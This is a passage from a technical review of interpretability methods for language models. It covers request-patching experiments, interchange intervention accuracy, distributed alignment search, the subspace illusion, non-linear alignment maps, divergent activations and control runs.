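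Suppose the target asks for the star, which is in panel 2 of its image, and the source asks for the heart, which is in panel 4 of a different image. The target's own heart is in panel 5, and the source's star is in panel 1. A swap can then lead to five different letters:

| Letter in the output | What moved from source to target |
|---|---|
| Panel 2 of the target (its star) | Nothing that affected the answer |
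| Panel 4 of the source (its heart) | The finished answer |
| Panel 5 of the target (its heart) | The request |
| Panel 1 of the target (where the source has its star) | The layout of the source's image |
| Panel 4 of the target (where the source has its heart) | The location that the source run had worked out |

The third row corresponds to *Paris*, or R1(C2). The last row separates a request from a location, which ORION's prompts do not do in every task.

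The researchers also guarded against choosing heads that scored well only by chance. They tested each of the model's 1,152 heads on 200 pairs of prompts and ranked them by effect. They used another 100 pairs to decide how many of the top heads to swap together, then measured the result on 500 new pairs. As a control, they swapped the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Swapping the whole state at the last token, a colon, had no effect up to layer 20. From layer 23 to 29 the swap transferred the location, and from layer 30 it copied the finished answer. It transferred the request in at most 6.2% of pairs at any layer. As in the belief stories, the model had matched the question to the context before the result reached the last token.

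The match took place at the word *star* in the question. Gandikota and colleagues identified 16 "binding heads" there, in layers 15 to 21. Swapping their outputs moved the location in 85.9% of the new pairs, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads. Separate swaps then showed how the match works, using the eight heads with the strongest effect for queries and the eight with the strongest effect for keys:

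| Swap at the shape's name in the question | What moved | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The request | 81.0% |
| Keys of the image | The layout | 83.1% |
| Queries and keys together | The location | 95.0% |

When the binding heads read the source image's values instead, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. These heads apparently retrieve only the shape's location, and the model reads the letter later. They also located panels by colour when the question asked for a colour, so they don't work only with shapes.

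A second group of 16 "relay heads", mostly in layers 19 to 23, copies the location to the last token. Swapping the values these heads read moved the location in 87.5% of pairs. When they were blocked from attending to the text, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when random heads were blocked. At the last token, a third group attends to the chosen panel and retrieves the letter.

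To check that the first two groups form a single route, the researchers changed the location at the word *star* but let only the relay heads read the altered state. The answer moved to the new location in 89.0% of pairs. When they instead let the relay heads read the original state and left everything else altered, the original answer returned in 99.8% of pairs.

### A request or a location at the last token

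All these experiments support the layer-level account, in which the models first determine what to retrieve and the answer appears in the last-token state only later. The filter heads also fit its description of the middle layers. When the question follows the list, the last token carries a criterion, and attention matches it against items the model has already processed. Layers 30 to 55 of an 80-layer model fall within the range where Variengien and Winsor found request-patching.

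The belief stories and the image strips complicate that description, because there the last token carries a location rather than a request. ORION's swaps might also have moved locations. This is unlikely in the story tasks, because the order of details varies. In factual recall, the context is a single name, so knowing where it appears wouldn't tell the model whether to give a capital or a continent. In the translation tasks, the names come in a fixed order, so the swaps could have moved locations. Shuffling that order between source and target would show whether they did.

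In the image study, a failed last-token swap did not mean that the model lacked a separate representation of the request. Swaps at that position moved the request in at most 6.2% of pairs, but the query swaps show that Qwen3-VL does represent the request separately from the context, in a few heads at an earlier word.

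## Scoring the two-step account as a causal model

The experiments so far compare a model's answers with the predictions of a verbal description. Causal abstraction replaces the description with a small program, so researchers can measure how well it fits the model. Variengien and Winsor wrote such a program for the two-step account and scored all 106 combinations of model and task against it.

Lorenz and Tull (2026) set out the general idea in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. A detailed model and a simpler one describe the same system, and a map translates states of the first into states of the second. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if intervening on the detailed model and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the simpler model. For example, speeding up the molecules of a gas and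 then calculating the pressure should give the same result as raising the temperature in the thermodynamic equations. Here the detailed model is the language model, and the interventions are activation swaps.

### The retrieval graph

The simple model is a causal graph, a set of variables connected by arrows in which each variable depends only on those with arrows leading to it. The graph for retrieval starts from the abstract description of a prompt, (C, R). One arrow leads from R to a variable for the request, and another leads from C to a variable for the context. Arrows from both variables lead to the answer, which the graph computes as R(C). No arrow connects the request and the context, so neither can influence the other. Another variable, called Nil, has no outgoing arrows, so swapping it should change nothing.

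An alignment states which part of the language model corresponds to each variable. With Alice's prompt as the source and Bob's as the target, the graph makes these predictions:

| Variable | Corresponding state in the model | Answer after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Nil | Last token, layer L1 | Bob |
| Request | Last token, layer L2 | Paris |
| Context | All earlier tokens, layer L2 | Alice |
| Answer | Last token, layer L3 | London |

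The alignment makes this a claim about the model's internals. Any model that answers correctly matches the graph's output on ordinary prompts, whatever its layers do.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the graph predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in the graph and in the network.

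Researchers usually average over all combinations of swaps, including several at once. Variengien and Winsor depart from this because a late swap in their graph cancels any earlier one. If the experimenter replaces the answer, it makes no difference whether the request changed too. Averaging over all combinations would count the same late swap several times, so they give each distinct swap equal weight. Let S(L) be the model's answer to the target prompt x2 after its last-token state at layer L has been replaced with the one from the source prompt x1. The score is then:

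IIA = average over pairs x1, x2 of ( [S(L1) = R2(C2)] + [S(L2) = R1(C2)] + [S(L3) = R1(C1)] ) / 3

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The formula printed in the paper mistakenly switches R2(C2) and R1(C1), as do its definitions of the limit layers. The reported scores cannot come from the printed formula. In the story tasks, R1(C1) and R2(C2) are the same only if both prompts ask the same question and have the same answer, which happens in about 7% to 11% of random pairs. Under the printed formula, a model that behaved exactly as the graph predicts would score at most about (0.11 + 1 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.41 before normalization.

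Normalized for chance and ordinary accuracy, the score exceeds 85% in 91 of the 106 combinations, and Variengien and Winsor conclude that the graph faithfully describes the models' internal processes on ORION. The graph always gives the correct answer, so the model's ordinary accuracy is a natural upper limit. A graph that also predicted the model's mistakes could score above 1.

### Two of the three terms are easy to satisfy

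The terms for L1 and L3 are high almost by construction. At L1, the target's answer still has more than 80% of its normal probability, so it usually remains the model's most probable answer, and the first term is close to its maximum. The same holds for the source's answer at L3.

Suppose both of these terms are perfect and the swap at L2 transfers the request with a normalized accuracy of only 0.55. The score is then:

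(1 + 0.55 + 1) / 3 = 0.85

A model could score (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67 even if no swap transferred the request, as long as swaps in early layers had no effect and swaps in late layers carried over the finished answer. A score of 0.85 is therefore a little over halfway between no transfer of the request and perfect transfer.

The results are probably better than this worst case. In the earlier measurement at L2, the swap gave R1(C2) at least 70% of its normal probability in 98 of the 106 combinations, so the middle term is rarely as low as 0.55. But the middle term alone would have been more informative than the average, because averaging it with two terms that are nearly always high makes it harder to see how well the request moves.

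Variengien and Winsor point out that a stricter threshold would artificially raise the score, because it moves L1 and L3 towards the ends of the network, where the architecture largely determines the outcome. They describe the threshold as a trade-off between a strict hypothesis and one that is easy to confirm. The same score is therefore more informative for Llama 2 70b, whose limit layers are close together, because the graph gives a definite prediction for nearly every layer. In a model where L1 and L3 are far apart, the many layers between them go untested, except for L2.

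Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe another limit of IIA in general: it uses only the answer the graph predicts after a swap and does not test the graph's variables or arrows. Suppose one graph labels every detail of the story in advance and then picks a label, while another searches the unlabelled story once the request is known. Both predict *Paris* after the swap at L2, so they receive the same score. For such cases, Lorenz and Tull propose a stronger condition, which requires each mechanism in the simple model to correspond to a specific arrangement of parts in the detailed one.

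### Why the context needs no test of its own

The formula has no term for the context, although the graph gives it a variable. Testing the context separately, by swapping the states of all the earlier tokens, would provide no independent support because it would only repeat the test of the request.

Compare two experiments at the same layer:

- Run the model on Bob's prompt and insert the last-token state from Alice's.
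- Run the model on Alice's prompt and insert the states of all earlier tokens from Bob's.

In both, the layers above the swap receive Alice's state at the last position and Bob's states everywhere else. These layers have nothing else to work with, so they must produce the same answer. If the first experiment gives *Paris*, so does the second. (The two prompts have to be equally long for the positions to line up exactly.)

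Likewise, inserting the earlier states from Alice's prompt into Bob's run is the same as inserting Bob's last-token state into Alice's run, which is why the graph predicts *Alice* for the context. Since Variengien and Winsor draw both prompts at random from the same set, the two experiments must also have the same average result. They left out the context term to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

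The equivalence also means that a successful swap at L2 shows only that the last-token state and the earlier states together are enough to produce *Paris*. It cannot separately show that the earlier states hold only the context, because they also include the target's question, which the later layers happen not to use.

### Sampling error and the choice of layers

Each score in the study is based on 100 pairs of prompts, and Variengien and Winsor report no confidence intervals for IIA. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides methods for calculating them. The first step is to state what the score estimates, which is an average over specified distributions of prompts and swaps. For ORION, the prompts are random pairs from a fixed set of 100 per task, and three swaps are weighted equally.

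If the number of pairs n is fixed in advance and each contributes a score between 0 and 1, the simplest interval uses Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average differs from the true one by no more than:

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.136, so a measured score of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from about 0.71 to 0.99. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would require 738 pairs. These figures apply before normalization, which stretches the scale. With an ordinary accuracy of 94% and a chance level of one third, the margin of 0.136 becomes about 0.22.

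The margin should also be wider because the researchers chose L2 as the best of many layers using the same pairs they scored it on. Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. This widens the margin from 0.136 to 0.189 for the 32 layers of Pythia-2.8b, and for 80 layers it would be 0.201. The experimenter could instead choose the layers on one set of pairs and score them on another, much as Gandikota and colleagues did with the attention heads of their vision-language model.

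A similar problem arises if researchers check the score after every few pairs and stop once it is high enough, because an ordinary interval is then too narrow. Asiaee therefore also uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks. In the simplest version, the margin after 100 pairs is about 0.26.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst possible spread of scores, so these margins are often wider than necessary. A newer method, based on betting, adapts to the spread in the data and gives much narrower intervals when nearly all swaps have the same result. Asiaee compared the two methods on GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Restoring between 3 and 13 attention heads recovered about 96% to 97% of the model's normal behaviour. After 2,000 samples, the margin was about 0.070 with Hoeffding's method and 0.005 with the betting method. For the set of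 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 samples to establish a recovery of at least 90%, while Hoeffding's needed 1,875. Many of ORION's scores are probably more precise than the calculation above implies, because a score near 1 leaves little room for variation.

The choice of swaps can matter more than sampling error. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, keeping those whose activity varied most. Asiaee then tested whether the reduced network still responded to swaps as the original did. The two agreed in 99.0% of cases when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

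Giving equal weight to L1, L2 and L3 is a choice of the same kind. In the example above, the average was 0.85 with equal weights but would be 0.55 with all the weight on L2. More data would narrow the interval around either number but wouldn't help determine which one to use. Asiaee says explicitly that the method makes an estimate reliable but cannot show that the proposed graph captures the causal structure of interest.

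### Learning which part of a state to swap

In the retrieval graph, the last-token state at L2 corresponds to the request. Muratore and Mathis call replacing the whole state "a rather crude baseline", because a model probably represents many variables in the same residual-stream vector. If the request occupies only part of the state, an experimenter could swap that part and leave the rest alone.

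Individual numbers in the vector usually don't correspond to single variables, so the part in question is more likely to be a subspace, a set of directions that may each involve all the numbers. Swapping a subspace follows this rule:

new state = P × source state + (I − P) × target state

The matrix P keeps only what lies within the subspace, and I − P keeps everything outside it.

The standard way to find such a subspace is distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). For the request in ORION's story task, it would work like this:

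1. Choose a layer, a position and the number of dimensions k that the request may occupy.
2. Rotate the coordinates of the source and target states in the same way, copy the first k numbers from source to target, and rotate back.
3. Look up the answer that the causal graph predicts for this swap, here *Paris*.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the model gives this answer more often, without changing the model's own weights.
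5. Measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The remaining dimensions hold everything that isn't in the graph, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls extraneous activity. Choosing k by hand requires trial and error, so *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with a learned mask that sets how many dimensions to swap.

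Swapping only a few dimensions could support a more specific claim than swapping the whole state. If it were enough to change the model's answer from *Bob* to *Paris* across many stories, the request would be at least partly separable from the rest of the state.

However, even a perfect score may not show what the subspace contains. The original DAS paper found perfect alignments for a variable that records whether one word implies another, but the subspace could be broken down into smaller parts that represented the identities of the words. The binary variable in the graph only summarized this information. A subspace for ORION's requests might likewise consist of separate pieces, such as the word *city* and the expected type of answer.

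### The subspace illusion

Learning the subspace also creates a new source of error, because the search accepts any direction that produces the desired answer, even one the model does not normally use for this purpose. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network small enough to work through by hand.

The network receives a number x and returns it unchanged. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first also contains x, but its weight is 0, so it has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. They call the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

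Let the target input be 1 and the source input 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the units one at a time gives:

- First unit: (5, 0, 1), output 1.
- Second unit: (1, 0, 1), output 1.
- Third unit: (1, 0, 5), output 5.

As expected, only the third unit transfers the source's number. Now swap along the diagonal direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source's component along v is 5/√2 and the target's is 1/√2. To replace one with the other, we add the difference, 4/√2, times v to the target state:

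(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third unit, but the third unit still has its old value. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the swap converted part of that difference into activity in the dormant second unit, which stays at 0 in an ordinary run. That activity changed the output.

This can easily happen in a transformer's MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers at each position and compresses them to 768 before adding the result to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for an illusion in the layer 8 MLP, using sentences that the model should complete with *Mary* rather than *John*. They trained DAS to find a single direction that represents which of the two names comes first. Earlier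 work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task, while the residual stream at the same layer carries the information.

The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average. Above that, the wrong name tends to have the higher logit, which is the intended effect of the swap.

| What the swap replaced | Reduction of the lead | Answers that changed |
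|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing all of the MLP's activations slightly helped the model keep its original answer, but replacing one direction removed almost half the correct name's lead. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers deleted the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. If the direction had carried the order of the names in ordinary runs, deleting that part should have made little difference.

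The swap changed only 4.2% of answers, so the illusion would have been easy to overlook if accuracy were the only measure. Makelov and colleagues still consider the effect important, since three components with effects of this size would together reverse the model's preference. They also use the illusion to explain why, as discussed earlier, the place where a fact can be edited is often not the place where tracing finds it. Editing a fact with a method such as ROME is approximately equivalent to swapping along one direction, so the edit may succeed through a dormant route at a layer that doesn't store the fact.

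Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under the technical definition, so a test based on that definition would reject explanations that its proponents accept. They also attribute the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces.

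The small network lends some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate its hidden coordinates so that the diagonal becomes the direction that carries the number, and the other two directions become disconnected and dormant, respectively. Which swap is genuine then depends on the choice of coordinates. They reply that the real cases are different, because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. That reply is fairly convincing for layer 8, where the model's weights determine which dimensions have no effect. One could still argue that the MLP contains two representations of the order that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues concede that this is possible but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

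Whichever side is right, an easy check is to compare swapping along a learned direction with swapping the whole activation at the same place. The two agree in the residual stream but not in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps in the residual stream are generally less prone to the illusion, which makes it less of a concern for ORION, where all swaps take place in the residual stream.

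### Alignments that fit almost any algorithm

DAS searches only over rotations, and thus only over linear subspaces. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and models may well encode some information in more complicated ways. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction. They allowed any reversible function, which they call an alignment map, to translate a layer's state into new coordinates, where the experimenter then makes the swap.

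They proved that, with unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always lead to different states in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, there is some state that would produce each possible output.
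- The network is large enough, and ordered in a suitable way, to give each variable of the algorithm its own place.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They show that the second almost always holds for randomly initialized transformers if the calculations are exact. The third may fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

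The second and third conditions roughly explain why the theorem is true. If every input has its own state, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the whole prompt from that state. The map can then be built so that each swap leads to a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. A high IIA in that case reflects what the map can do and is weak evidence of how the network solves the task.

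Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names recur, then uses that order to choose the answer. With a flexible map, the IIA on held-out pairs reached 100% even in models with random weights. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their score rose during training along with the model's accuracy.

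A second experiment shows that conclusions about layers can depend on the type of map. It used a small three-layer network that takes two pairs of items and determines whether the pairs are either both matching or both non-matching. With linear maps, IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. An experimenter would have concluded that the separate comparisons were available mainly in the earlier layers. With a flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers.

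The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. One of the three algorithms they tried on the small network stayed at about 50% with every type of map, which they attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. Conversely, several algorithms may fit the same network, a result for which they cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

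Linear maps may miss information that the model encodes in other ways, while flexible maps can make the model appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and compare the problem to the unresolved debate about how powerful a probe should be. Because of this problem, Muratore and Mathis use only linear subspaces.

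Swapping the whole last-token state avoids the dilemma because it involves no learned map. The experimenter copies the vector unchanged and chooses only the layer and the thresholds. With at most 80 layers to choose from, there is far too little freedom to make an untrained model answer *Paris*. The simple form of the subspace illusion can't arise either. A dormant direction has the same value in both runs, so copying it changes nothing, and because the experimenter replaces every direction, differences along the others can't alter that value.

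Swapping the whole state is coarse. It can show that the request is somewhere among several thousand numbers, but not which of them represent it or what else the model needs from the same state. ORION's results would support a more precise graph if swapping only a linear subspace, trained on some stories and tested on others, transferred the request about as well as swapping the whole state.

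## Whether a model with a swapped state still works normally

Interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the answers a model gives after a swap. When a swap makes Pythia-2.8b answer *Paris*, the model may be doing what it normally does when asked for the city in Bob's story, or it may be reaching the same word in a way it never uses on ordinary text. To conclude from the swap that the model normally retrieves answers late, we have to assume that the upper layers treat the altered state as they would treat a state from a natural prompt.

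### One run with two questions

After a swap at layer L2, the model has a mix of activations from two prompts that never occurs naturally. The last position holds Alice's question about the city, but later attention heads can still read the tokens of Bob's question, which is about the character. On ordinary prompts the last position and the question tokens always agree, so the model was never trained on a conflict between them.

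In most of ORION's combinations of model and task, the requested answer keeps most of its normal probability after a swap, which suggests that the conflict between the swapped state and the prompt doesn't confuse the model in those cases. When a swap fails, we can't tell from the output whether the state lacked a separate request or the upper layers couldn't use the request in unfamiliar surroundings.

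In their side experiment with misleading text, Variengien and Winsor found states that worked in their own runs but not in another. The small Pythia-410m still named the right city in 84% of cases despite the repeated Russian sentence. But when they inserted the last-token states from these prompts into the checked prompt, which also asked for the city, the answer changed in 76% of cases, compared with 13% for states from prompts without a misleading passage. They suspect that the passage changes the model's internal state considerably even when the most probable answer stays the same.

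If the model gave the expected answer in an abnormal way, that would be worse than an obvious failure, because the output would look like a success. Ruling this out requires examining what the upper layers do after the swap.

### A natural prompt for comparison

Variengien and Winsor compared the swapped run with a run on a reference prompt, which joins the target's story to the source's question. In the running example, the reference prompt is Bob's story followed by the question about the city. The model should answer *Paris* here too, but without any intervention or second question.

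They made this comparison on Pythia-2.8b, using the test described earlier. In that test, a swap at layer 16 replaced a question about the season with one about the main character's name, and the model then gave the name a probability of 0.69. The heads that had attended to the season and promoted it mostly stopped doing so, and other heads began to attend to the name and promote it.

These heads behaved much as they did on the reference prompts. Their attention to the name was 7% lower on average, and their direct effect on the answer was 11% lower. The direct effect of the MLPs was 4.8% higher. The lists of top contributing components overlapped by 57%.

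The heads at the last position attended to the name in the story slightly more on natural prompts than after the swap. This is useful evidence against one objection to the argument for late retrieval, that on ordinary prompts the model may already have retrieved the answer at the question's tokens and only copies it from there to the last position. If that were the main route, the heads would probably attend to the name less on natural prompts. Some of the answer may still come through the question's tokens, which could be one reason the heads contributed less after the swap.

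The percentages make the two runs look more alike than they may be. Variengien and Winsor define the change in direct effect as:

relative variation = (direct effect after the swap − direct effect on the reference prompt) / total effect on the reference prompt

Read literally, −11% means that the heads lost 11% of the total effect, not 11% of their own share. If they normally supplied half of the total, they would have lost more than a fifth of their contribution. Larger changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average.

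The swapped run and its reference run overlap by 57%, which is more than the 33% overlap between different natural prompts that ask for the character's name. Repeated measurements of the same prompt overlap by 73% to 83%, so measurement noise probably doesn't account for all of the difference between the swapped run and its reference run. Both comparison figures come from the section on attention heads.

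Even a perfect match would have covered only the last step, in which components write to the logits. The heads might attend to the right name because other components, somewhere above layer 16, had prepared their queries in an unusual way. The comparison also covers only one model and one pair of questions, in the version of the task where the last words of the prompt depend on the question. Variengien and Winsor call the case study preliminary.

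### Changing only where the heads look

If retrieval consisted only of attending to the right word, an experimenter could make the model answer a different question by redirecting its attention. Variengien and Winsor tried this on the season prompts:

1. Run the model on the reference prompt and store how much attention each head pays to each word of the story.
2. Run the model on the season prompt, and give every head the stored attention weights for the story.
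3. Rescale the weights so that they still add up to one, and leave everything else as it is.

The heads now attend to the character's name, but the last-token state still comes from a prompt about the season. The model assigns a probability of only 0.14 to the name and 0.06 to the season, which leaves 0.80 for words that answer neither question. The table compares this result with the last-token swap. Direct effects are shown as relative changes from the reference run.

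| Measure | Last-token swap | Attention swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the name | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Direct effect of the heads | −11% | +9% |
| Direct effect of the MLPs | +5% | −26% |
| Overlap of top components with the reference run | 57% | 56% |

The attention heads contributed at least as much as on the reference prompt, so the shortfall is in the MLPs. The overlap in top components was practically the same for both swaps, although only one made the model answer the new question. A similar list of top components is therefore weak evidence that a model works normally.

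Variengien and Winsor conjecture that the late MLPs detect the conflict. In the attention swap, the last position still holds the question about the season, so the MLPs may detect that a name doesn't match this question and lower the name's logit. A last-token swap replaces the question along with everything else at that position, so the MLPs would have no conflict to detect. Earlier work had found MLPs that correct errors in this way, which is a form of the self-repair covered in the next section. The conjecture was untested on this task when Variengien and Winsor proposed it, and they say it needs further experiments.

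A simpler possible explanation is that some MLPs raise the logits of all names whenever the question asks for a name. These MLPs would contribute on the reference prompt and after the last-token swap, when the last position holds such a question, but not after the attention swap, when it holds a question about the season. As the section on attention heads noted, the formula for direct effects appears to count such general boosts, so the MLPs' contribution would fall even if none of them detected a conflict.

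The two explanations predict different logits for names that don't occur in the story. If a general boost is missing, these logits should also be lower than on the reference prompt. If the MLPs suppress an answer that doesn't fit, the drop should mainly affect the name the heads attended to.

### Altered states that a model never produces by itself

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines the same assumption for interventions in general. The researchers call a state divergent if it lies outside the range of states the model produces on natural inputs. They mainly measure divergence with the earth mover's distance. For two sets of equal size, this is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each natural state with a different altered one. They judge whether it is large by comparing it with the distance between two sets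 of natural states.

The researchers tested three methods on Llama models: adding the average difference between two kinds of states, replacing a state with its reconstruction from separate features, and swapping a subspace learned with a version of DAS. All three produced states that were further from natural states than sets of natural states were from each other. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

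In a last-token swap, the inserted vector is natural because it comes from a real run. Only its combination with the states at the other positions is new. A proof in the same study shows why such combinations tend to be unnatural. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the origin. Exchanging parts always produces a natural state only if every value of one part naturally occurs with every value of the others.

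Prompts don't meet this condition. A prompt's tokens determine its states at every position, so a last-token state that encodes a request for the city doesn't naturally occur after a question about the character. Nearly every swap between different prompts therefore produces a divergent combination of states, but the divergence matters only if it affects the conclusion.

A swap can be harmless even if it creates a state the model never produces by itself, when the later layers don't respond to the difference. Suppose a layer uses only the sign of a number that is usually about 5 in long stories and about 1 in short ones. If a swap puts a 1 into a long story, the later computation is the same because both numbers are positive.

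Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A divergence may change what one layer computes without changing the final output, because a later layer cancels the difference. That wouldn't undermine the claim that the upper layers as a whole retrieve the answer, but it could invalidate a claim about one head in those layers.

### The right answer through an unused route

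The same study gives an example of a misleading divergence, using a small network with three hidden units. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' activities add up to more than zero:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example of A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second example of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both examples of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First example of B, shifted towards A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

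In the last row, an experimenter has added the average difference between A and B to the first example of B. The network now assigns it to A, as intended, with the same score as a real example of A. But the score comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input. The experimenter would have confirmed a hypothesis about how the network recognizes A by using a route the network doesn't normally use. When the researchers moved the altered input to the nearest point between the natural examples of A, the third unit switched off and the network no longer assigned the input to A.

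A divergence can also go unnoticed until the context changes. The researchers added a third class, C, and a number representing the context to the network. In the altered state, a context value above 0.75 changes the answer from A to C, whereas in natural states a value below 1 never produces C. An experimenter who tested only low values would find nothing wrong. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the states and repeating it in different contexts. For request-patching, repeating it in different contexts would mean varying the target's stories and question wording, which ORION does to some extent.

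They also propose a test for cases in which a divergence counts as harmless only if it never changes the output. The experimenter finds the natural states closest to the altered one, isolates the part of the altered state that doesn't fit their pattern, and adds this part to many other natural states. If no output changes, the divergence is probably harmless. The test is approximate and can miss effects that appear only in contexts outside the sample.

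### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

To reduce this divergence, the researchers add a penalty when training a subspace. They average natural states that have the properties the swap is meant to produce. The penalty grows with the distance between the swapped state and this average, and with the difference in their directions. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy.

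On artificial data with two known features, training with a version of this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance along those features from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned subspaces were also more accurate on classes absent from their training. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. The researchers caution that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of activating unused routes but doesn't eliminate it.

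Such a penalty can't apply to a whole-state swap, which has no learned subspace. But the reference prompt supplies a natural state with the intended question and story, so an experimenter could still use the same idea to compare the states in the layers above the swap with those on the reference prompt. If the two runs become more similar from layer to layer, the conflict probably isn't affecting later computation, but if they move apart, some later component is responding to it.

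### Hybrids that score outside the range of both parents

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives evidence from trained language models that a hybrid can behave unlike either of its sources. Instead of mixing two prompts, these hybrids mix a base model with a version of it that has had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Laubrock either combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other, or copied states at chosen positions between their runs on the same prompt.

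The models had to judge whether German textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Laubrock measured their sensitivity, d′, which is 0 at chance and negative if a model tends to rate the human texts as more AI-like. If each part of a hybrid simply contributed its share, the hybrid should score between the two versions. In Apertus 1.5 8B, several didn't:

| Model | d′ |
|---|---|
| Base version | 0.43 |
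| Fine-tuned version | −0.04 |
| First layer fine-tuned, the rest base | 0.73 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, the rest base | −0.50 |
| Base version with the fine-tuned version's states after the text, swapped at layer 12 | −0.48 |

In Apertus, 6 of the 18 combinations of layers scored reliably outside the range between the two versions' scores, as did 4 of 18 in another model, OLMo 2. All the combined models could still produce fluent text, so fluency is not enough to show that a model works normally.

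To test whether combining layers generally disrupts a model, Laubrock repeated the procedure with true and false statements, which both versions judged about equally well. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids and only one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range. However, the models performed far above chance on this task but close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can easily change how a model ranks the texts. Laubrock points out that a proper control would use a judgment that is also close to chance but unaffected by fine-tuning.

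These results show that the size of a swap's effect can be a poor measure of how much the swapped part contributes in an ordinary run. Copying the fine-tuned version's states lowered the score by almost twice the difference between the two versions' scores. The results don't show how often request-patching has such effects. In ORION's experiments, both prompts run through the same model, so the upper layers at least receive states from the lower layers they were trained with.

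### Control runs and their expected results

A few more runs can separate the effect of moving a request from the effects of disturbing the model. The table shows these runs for Bob's prompt, which asks for the character. The swap under test inserts Alice's question about the city at L2 and should produce *Paris*.

| Control run | Expected result | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
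| Insert Bob's own last-token state | *Bob*, with the same probability as before | An error in the code |
| Insert a state that asks for the character in Alice's story | *Bob*, with nearly the same probability | The swap does damage even when the questions agree |
| Insert a state from a weather report | Neither *Bob* nor *Paris* at its usual rate | *Bob*: the upper layers can reread the question. *Paris*: they favour cities without a request |
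| Instead of selected heads, swap equally many random heads | *Bob* | Any disturbance of this size can change the answer |
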